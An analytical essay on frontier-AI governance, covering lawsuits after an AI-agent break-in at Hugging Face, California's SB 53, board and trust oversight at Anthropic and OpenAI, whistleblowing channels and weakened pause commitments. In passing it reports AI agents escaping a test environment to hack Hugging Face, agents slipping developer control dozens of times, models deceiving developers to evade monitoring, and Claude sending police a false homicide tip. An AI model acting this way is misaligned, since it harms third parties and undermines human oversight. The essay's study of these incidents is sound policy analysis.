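The suits that followed the Hugging Face break-in rely mainly on other laws. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". On 12 November four advocacy groups sued OpenAI and four of its competitors (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California filed its own suit four days later (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

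| Plaintiff | Defendants | Laws cited | SB 53 | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, based on the state's computer-crime law | Not among the reported claims | Court orders, no damages |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law | Not cited in the caption | Court orders |
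| State of California | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Not cited in the caption | Court orders and civil penalties |

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for breaking another law. A breach of SB 53 could therefore, in principle, support the state's claim even though the caption does not mention SB 53.

LASST's suit relies on the state's computer-crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing someone's computer system without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a California law, in effect since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI might still argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens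 of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the break-in. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The state's complaint relies more heavily on OpenAI's public statements. It alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

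If the state wins on this ground, a company's safety promises could have legal force wherever it makes them, including in a blog post outside its framework. Rewriting the promise later would not change what the company had already told its customers. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, because it concerns the danger to the public.

The complaint also shows that even the state has difficulty detecting breaches. The Attorney General's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. SB 53 does not give the state an auditor inside the company who could have seen the rest.

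### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face incident fell outside existing disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI had disclosed the incident voluntarily.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. The break-in injured no one and caused no catastrophe. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test was designed to elicit some of what its agents did, although it had not meant them to leave the test environment.

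The rest of the law applied to some extent, because a framework must cover the risks of internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. But OpenAI did not present the restrictions on its hacking tests as terms of its framework, so there was little to enforce under the duty to follow the framework.

OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to keep models from circumventing internal controls. The change would close a gap and would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so OpenAI would not bear the burden alone.

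The proposed definition, however, covers only conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify, but the false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably would not, since Claude submitted it through an ordinary web form.

### Changing the text before following it

SB 53 holds a company to the current version of its framework, so the company can weaken the framework without anyone's permission and then comply with the weaker version. The law raises pS, the expected penalty for a breach, but it adds to R, the burden of revising the promise, only by requiring the company to publish and defend the change.

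The thirty-day rule also lets a company explain a change after acting on it. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could still have launched Claude Opus 4 eight days after narrowing its security standard, then waited another 22 days to publish and justify the new standard. The law does not specify whether the published text or the newer, unpublished one binds the company in the meantime. If changes took effect only on publication, companies could not act on them before making them public.

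Even so, the rule can expose a company that makes a change without explaining it, as xAI appears to have done when it dropped its numerical release threshold for dishonesty on 30 June 2026. If the revised document was xAI's framework under SB 53, the company had until 30 July to publish a justification. Replacing a release threshold is very likely a material change, and the state could prove the omission from public documents alone.

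Legal minimums can also lead companies to weaken stricter promises. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations as its reason for discussing improvements to its framework less often. Its new interval is twelve months, which is also the longest that SB 53 allows between reviews.

The European approach is less exposed to this problem because the basic duties are in the AI Act itself. A company can rewrite its framework, but it still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can judge the new text inadequate. The Act's duties are more general than those in a good framework, so the protection depends on how demanding the Commission is.

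Writing stricter standards into law also has a drawback. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the rules by which others judge them. Ball's argument is a good reason to let companies revise their methods, but a much weaker one for letting them lower the level of safety they promise without anyone's approval.

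### Two documents for one company

A company can also leave its voluntary commitments unchanged and write a separate document to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, its Frontier Governance Framework.

Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Gallagher is right, the detailed promises rest on norms, and the legally binding ones require little of the company. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably find that it had complied, but would learn almost nothing about whether it had followed the Responsible Scaling Policy.

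A promise becomes firmer when a company moves it into the compliance document, because a breach can then lead to a penalty and a material change requires a public justification within thirty days. But the company also has a reason to word the promise more cautiously, since a prosecutor can test its conduct against each specific commitment.

A company may have legitimate reasons to keep its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. It may want to publish ambitious goals that it could miss, and it would probably stop if every missed goal were a legal violation. The compliance document can also follow the structure of the laws while the voluntary policy changes with the research.

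The law still partly covers promises that a company makes only in its voluntary policy. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If Anthropic said it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy while knowing that it wasn't, the state could sue over the statement.

The state could also argue that the voluntary policy is a framework under SB 53, which defines one as documented "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's policy fits that description well. The company could reply that it had published a different document as its framework and that the law requires only one. If a court accepted this reply, companies could choose which of their promises were enforceable.

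### The export-control order against Anthropic

The US government's strongest intervention against a frontier developer in 2026 relied on export controls, not on a company promise. On 12 June, after the Amazon report on Fable 5's safeguards, the government issued a directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Fable and Mythos, according to CSIS. Anthropic withdrew both models, and full access returned on 1 July.

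The government could issue the order without showing that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic could not have avoided the order by amending the policy. Losing its two best models for almost three weeks probably cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

That power gives companies a strong reason to avoid releases that alarm the government, but a much weaker one to keep their published commitments. A company could lose access to its market despite keeping every commitment, or face no order despite quietly breaking several. The White House's executive order of the same month didn't change this, since it set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models.

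## Boards, responsible officers and staff who report problems

Courts and regulators mostly act after a release. Before a release, the people who can object usually work for the company or sit on its board, and most safety frameworks describe their powers only vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

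These scores cover only what a company has written down, so a company with a strict but undocumented committee would score badly. But such a committee could disappear without anyone outside the company noticing.

### One release decision at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves model releases. This officer is a member of staff who also carries out the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and receives reports of breaches.

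The full argument for going ahead belongs in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps. The chief executive and the responsible officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can proceed. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the colleagues' criticisms afterwards.

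The board and the Trust must approve a decision only when it relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that the model adds little to existing dangers. The responsible officer makes judgement calls on how to apply the policy, and so may also decide whether this exception applies, even though the officer would lose the final word if it did. If a new model arrives between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

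Employees can object too, if they know enough. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance saw it, but now they get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. As a result, fewer people can tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

A board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive regardless of the safety policy, so the power to choose the directors may be the strongest internal check on a release.

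### The Trust behind Anthropic's board

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements designed to insulate them from financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it could at first choose one of five directors, a number that rises in stages to three.

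By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from the company's certificate of incorporation that the Trust fills four seats, one of which was vacant. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected the seventh director. The Trust's directors can outvote the others four to three when every seat is filled, but with one of their seats empty the same dispute ends in a tie, which Dario Amodei breaks as chief executive.

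The Trust has little direct say over individual releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions but that Anthropic has not disclosed the Trust's terms.

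Those terms may determine who can dismantle the Trust. The 2023 account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described a way for a large majority of stockholders to amend them without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the certificate in force in October 2026 and presumes it is in the unpublished trust agreement.

The listing would further limit the Trust's power. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders will control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees will get stock that votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust could resist investors who wanted a faster launch, but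 not founders and employees who agreed on one. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### OpenAI's committee and the two attorneys general

At OpenAI, company leaders decide on a release after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, which they can override. Above them, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent's board can require more safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee could therefore have stopped GPT-6 Astra after the leaders approved it.

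This power has unusual legal backing. OpenAI originally proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed for changes. OpenAI instead turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and left the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return for the state not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by both sides, contains similar terms.

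The committee must remain part of the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that scrutinised the restructuring, called this rule "a critical foundational requirement". Anthropic's directors have no such rule and must balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

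California can take a dispute over the agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent. This makes the agreement much more binding than a safety framework. But OpenAI needs to give only advance notice, not get consent, to materially change the committee's authority. The agreement also states that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. If OpenAI gave notice and then removed that power, California could sue for breach, and OpenAI could reply that the notice rule implies that such changes are allowed.

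The nonprofit's board can also give up the stock through which it controls the company, though it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The two states require only two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The others may sit on both boards and so oversee their own decisions.

Even a clear legal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. A committee that halted a lucrative launch might face similar pressure.

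| Power | Basis | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's officer approves releases | Responsible Scaling Policy | A board decision, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic's board and Trust approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Responsible Scaling Policy | A board decision, after consulting the Trust |
| The Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors | Certificate of incorporation and unpublished trust agreement | Partly unknown; after the listing, founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
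| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Preparedness Framework | An edit by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's committee can halt a release | Board resolution, contract and the 2025 terms | Advance notice to California, and possibly a court case |
| OpenAI's company directors consider only the mission on safety | Certificate of incorporation and the 2025 terms | A charter amendment, which California could contest |

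At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes to the policy that limits their own decisions. The board must approve these changes, so R, the difficulty of revising a promise, is higher than if management could edit the text alone. The Trust can't veto an amendment, but it could later replace directors who approved one.

A blocked launch would be the best evidence that one of these bodies has real power. No release that an internal body stopped or delayed appears in the attorneys general's terms or in the log of policy changes that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website. Directors may have objected privately and early enough for management to fix the problem, or they may have approved everything. The Trust did gain formal powers in April 2026, when version 3.2 of the policy allowed it to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

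### Reporting a breach from inside

Directors depend on management for most of what they know, so they may hear of a breach only if an employee reports it. In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies it had not published. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the officer.

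Anthropic published a revised version in March 2026 that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. Under version 3.4 of the main policy, Anthropic must offer staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Any report about the officer must go to at least one board member. Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and its board chair, so the old route would satisfy this rule, and the change may be smaller than it seems.

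Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the channel is unused or full of serious complaints.

The most detailed public admission came from a company review, not from a staff report. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short during the policy's first year:

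- It completed its latest evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the specified test tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic was candid about small lapses, which it judged had created no more than minimal risk. But its remedies included weakening the rules it had not met. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

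California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees who report that they reasonably believe the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

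The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. It applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not to reports made to a newspaper.

Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy might not violate SB 53. To be protected by SB 53, an employee who reported such a breach might have to show reasonable grounds for believing that it endangered the public. Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, but it could amend that promise.

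Contracts can also discourage people from speaking up. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Other employees who see such enforcement may judge the risk of speaking up by it more than by the written policy.

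### Warnings at OpenAI and missing names at Google DeepMind

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that security warnings from OpenAI staff had gone unheeded. In the Hugging Face break-in, too, leaders missed the significance of what one team had seen in May. Protection from retaliation would probably not have helped, because colleagues already had the information. Someone with the authority to stop the tests needed to act on it.

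OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts helps when monitoring software detects a problem, but an engineer who thinks the whole test environment is unsafe still has to persuade a manager or a committee. The Safety and Security Committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have demanded changes to the tests, but only if the warnings reached it.

It is harder to tell who would receive such a warning at Google DeepMind. Its February 2025 framework named three councils with a role in reviewing the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

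The new wording lets a company reorganise its committees without rewriting its framework. But employees can't easily take an objection to an unnamed body, and outsiders can't ask whether it met or what it decided. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended clear decision-making authority and an executive risk officer. The independent board committee that Google promised in the September accord could fill part of this gap, if Google gives it the power to stop a release.

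## Promises to pause or withhold a dangerous model

A body that can stop a release still needs a rule for when to do so. In the most demanding safety frameworks, that rule was a promise to stop training a model, or withhold it from the public, until the right safeguards were ready. This part of an if-then commitment would matter most if a model turned out to be very dangerous, and it rests almost entirely on norms.

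### Why no software carries out a pause

Inertia helps a company keep a promise to run a filter, but it makes a promise to pause harder to keep, because training continues until someone stops it. A company can break a promise to pause without undoing anything, so U in the enforcement model is close to zero.

Companies could automate parts of a pause. The software that assigns chips to jobs could block a very large training run until two executives approved it, or suspend a run when a safety test was overdue. But people would still have to decide which results count as dangerous, whether the safeguards are adequate and when to resume. The company also owns the machines and can change the settings. These controls would be hard to remove only if removing them required approval from someone outside the company, and none of the companies compared below has promised that.

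A company also has an unusually strong incentive to break the promise, because it could lose its place at the frontier during a long pause. Anthropic addressed this risk in version 1.0 of its policy by promising to manage its plans and finances so that it could withstand a pause in training or a long delay before release. In version 2.0, it promised instead to write procedures and run exercises for a pause, and to set expectations among "internal stakeholders" that one might come.

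### How Anthropic's promise changed

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to keep them safe. To notice this in time, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests could therefore quadruple its effective compute before the next round and still have two-thirds of the amount expected to be dangerous.

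If a model triggered a test and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the level after that and put the required security in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them.

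In version 1.0, Anthropic also ruled out counting a model as safer on the grounds that rivals had released equally dangerous ones, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to try other measures before a pause. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't apply them immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If interim measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer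 was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 2.1 removed another possible reason to stop. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it first activated ASL-3. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it added some higher thresholds in the same revision.

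Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the threshold for automating AI research.

| Version | When Anthropic promises to stop or delay | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Whenever safeguards for the next level aren't ready | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
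| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | When neither the required safeguards nor interim measures are adequate | A rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026), with a clear lead | When it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Losing its significant lead |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026), with careful rivals | When its own safeguards are weaker than theirs | Matching them, or lacking strong evidence that all of them are careful |

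Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds to them if rivals are careful or far behind. The promise also no longer covers most of the dangers that older versions addressed. If a model became able to help design new biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but neither delay promise would apply unless the model could also automate research.

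Later revisions kept these promises but changed what triggers them. Under version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic specifies that the second test concerns the overall pace of progress, so a model would not meet it if AI tools made research much faster but a slowdown in other sources of progress offset the gain. This is a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but it means AI could do much of Anthropic's research without triggering either promise.

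Version 3.1 made it explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic acknowledges in its update log that this was already true. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, an attitude that an auditor could hardly test.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

All four companies have weakened or eliminated commitments to pause, according to the AI Safety Index reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The companies did this in different ways.

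OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Zhu's September 2026 collection contains no later version of the framework.

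Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In its February 2025 framework, the company warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many rivals could go without them before the clause applied, or commit to announcing when it relied on the clause. If the company did not adopt a safeguard, outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether it had broken its promise or the condition had not been met.

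Meta's February 2025 framework required the company to stop developing any model rated Critical, and its rule for a model rated High was "Do not release". In 2026 Meta changed the rule for High models to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be modest, because the older text already let Meta release a High model after reducing its risk to a moderate level. But managers who wanted to launch such a model used to have to show that it no longer belonged in the High category, whereas now launching is the expected outcome and the argument is about which safeguards to add.

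### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest defence of version 3.0. Karnofsky, who had earlier set out the general form of if-then commitments in a Carnegie Endowment primer, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, so this is an insider's account, though a frank one.

Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping to make weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. Anthropic's own announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also states that the science of evaluation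 can't yet settle such questions.

A pause rule can work even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed one if it couldn't show otherwise, which is why it activated ASL-3. Putting the burden of proof on the company settles unclear cases, but the company may then have to stop on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else to stop.

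Karnofsky also writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and that people generally took the old policy to require security against state hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or limiting the models' use so severely that the effect would be similar. This gave Anthropic an especially strong incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but describes feeling "enormous" pressure.

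The old policy produced results when its goals were difficult but achievable. Karnofsky credits it with getting several departments to cooperate on resistance to jailbreaks, which might otherwise have been nobody's priority. But the policy still included the threat of a pause then, and a roadmap without that threat may not work as well. Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mostly from potential embarrassment, though he admits that the question is open.

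Anthropic's main argument in its new text is that a lone pause might not make the world safer. If careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and those that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan likewise told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

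Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had already argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors in billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate a promise that reduced their returns. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the rewrite as a broken commitment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the rewrite weakened the commitment rather than broke it. But Karnofsky accepts that the company gave people the impression of a firm promise to pause.

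The older text already had an exception for careless rivals, so it never required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund considered whether the company should have kept the promise and used that exception when necessary, but concluded that this would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They still think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

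A unilateral pause could also serve as a warning. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have shown that it took the risk seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects that in the grey zone most people would see a pause as crying wolf. Both are plausible, and the outcome probably depends on whether the company can publish evidence that alarms people who don't already agree with it.

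### The competitive argument as a game

Suppose two companies each have a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and each must decide whether to pause. The table gives invented payoffs for a company under each of three attitudes. The payoffs account for both the company's profits and its fear of a disaster, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| Attitude | Both pause | It continues alone | Both continue | It pauses alone |
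|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tempted | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconcerned | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

If the rival is certain to continue, every company in the table does better by continuing too, and even a worried company gets 1 instead of 0. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument, and it assumes that a second dangerous model adds little to the danger from the first. If the company's own model added so much risk that a worried company's payoff for "both continue" fell to −1, pausing alone would be the better choice. Pausing alone also makes sense when the rival is too far behind to catch up, which is roughly the situation in which Anthropic still promises to delay.

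Two worried companies can keep a conditional pause going. If each pauses as long as the other does, neither gains by switching, because pausing together is worth 4 to each and continuing alone is worth 3. But if both are already continuing, neither will stop first, because continuing together is worth 1 and pausing alone is worth 0. Each company's better choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to the other pausing. Pausing is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so pausing is better when q is above one half. Verification could move both companies from continuing to pausing by raising q, without changing what either wants.

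Companies tempted to break a promise to pause are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the other does. Suppose they agree to pause, and an inspector catches secret training with probability d, early enough for the rival to resume before it falls behind. A company that cheats gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 3d. Each company gets 3 if both keep the agreement, so the agreement holds when the inspector catches more than a third of secret training in time for the rival to respond.

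An unconcerned company prefers a race to a joint pause, so only a penalty will deter it from violating the pause, even if detection is certain. The penalty must be greater than 1 if detection is certain, and greater than 4 if the inspector catches half of all violations.

Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Those companies resemble the unconcerned company. If Karnofsky is right, a conditional pause among the careful companies will last only while the others are too far behind to exploit it. After that, the penalty for not pausing would have to come from law.

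Anthropic's remaining promises are conditional in this sense, but they include no means of verification. They require Anthropic to have strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, yet it has promised only its "best efforts" to assess them. The September accord requires auditors, but they report to a committee of the audited company's board, so rivals could rely on their findings only if the companies shared them quickly.

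In the game, a pause is also all or nothing. A delay of a few weeks sets a company back far less than one of several years, and companies accepted such short delays in 2026.

### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

OpenAI paused training and held back a release that summer. Its own statements describe a more complicated sequence of events than some accounts, which connect the training pause to a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra.

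| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet; also paused certain frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
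| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused earlier |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold; some smaller experimental runs were still on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software scores the results. OpenAI said the pause came after the break-in. If it began when OpenAI stopped its hacking tests around 20 July, it ended before the first warning about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the wider slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also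 told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in specifically.

The Preparedness Framework had a clearer role in OpenAI's handling of Astra itself. OpenAI cited the framework in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) when it reported the results and restricted work on the model. OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-3. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the decision as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

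It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The April 2025 text called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new security rules, and smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run four days before it announced the Critical rating. OpenAI could reply that it had set and met the new standard by then, or that the rule didn't apply while the rating was still uncertain. Nobody outside the company has published a check of either claim or of which runs stopped.

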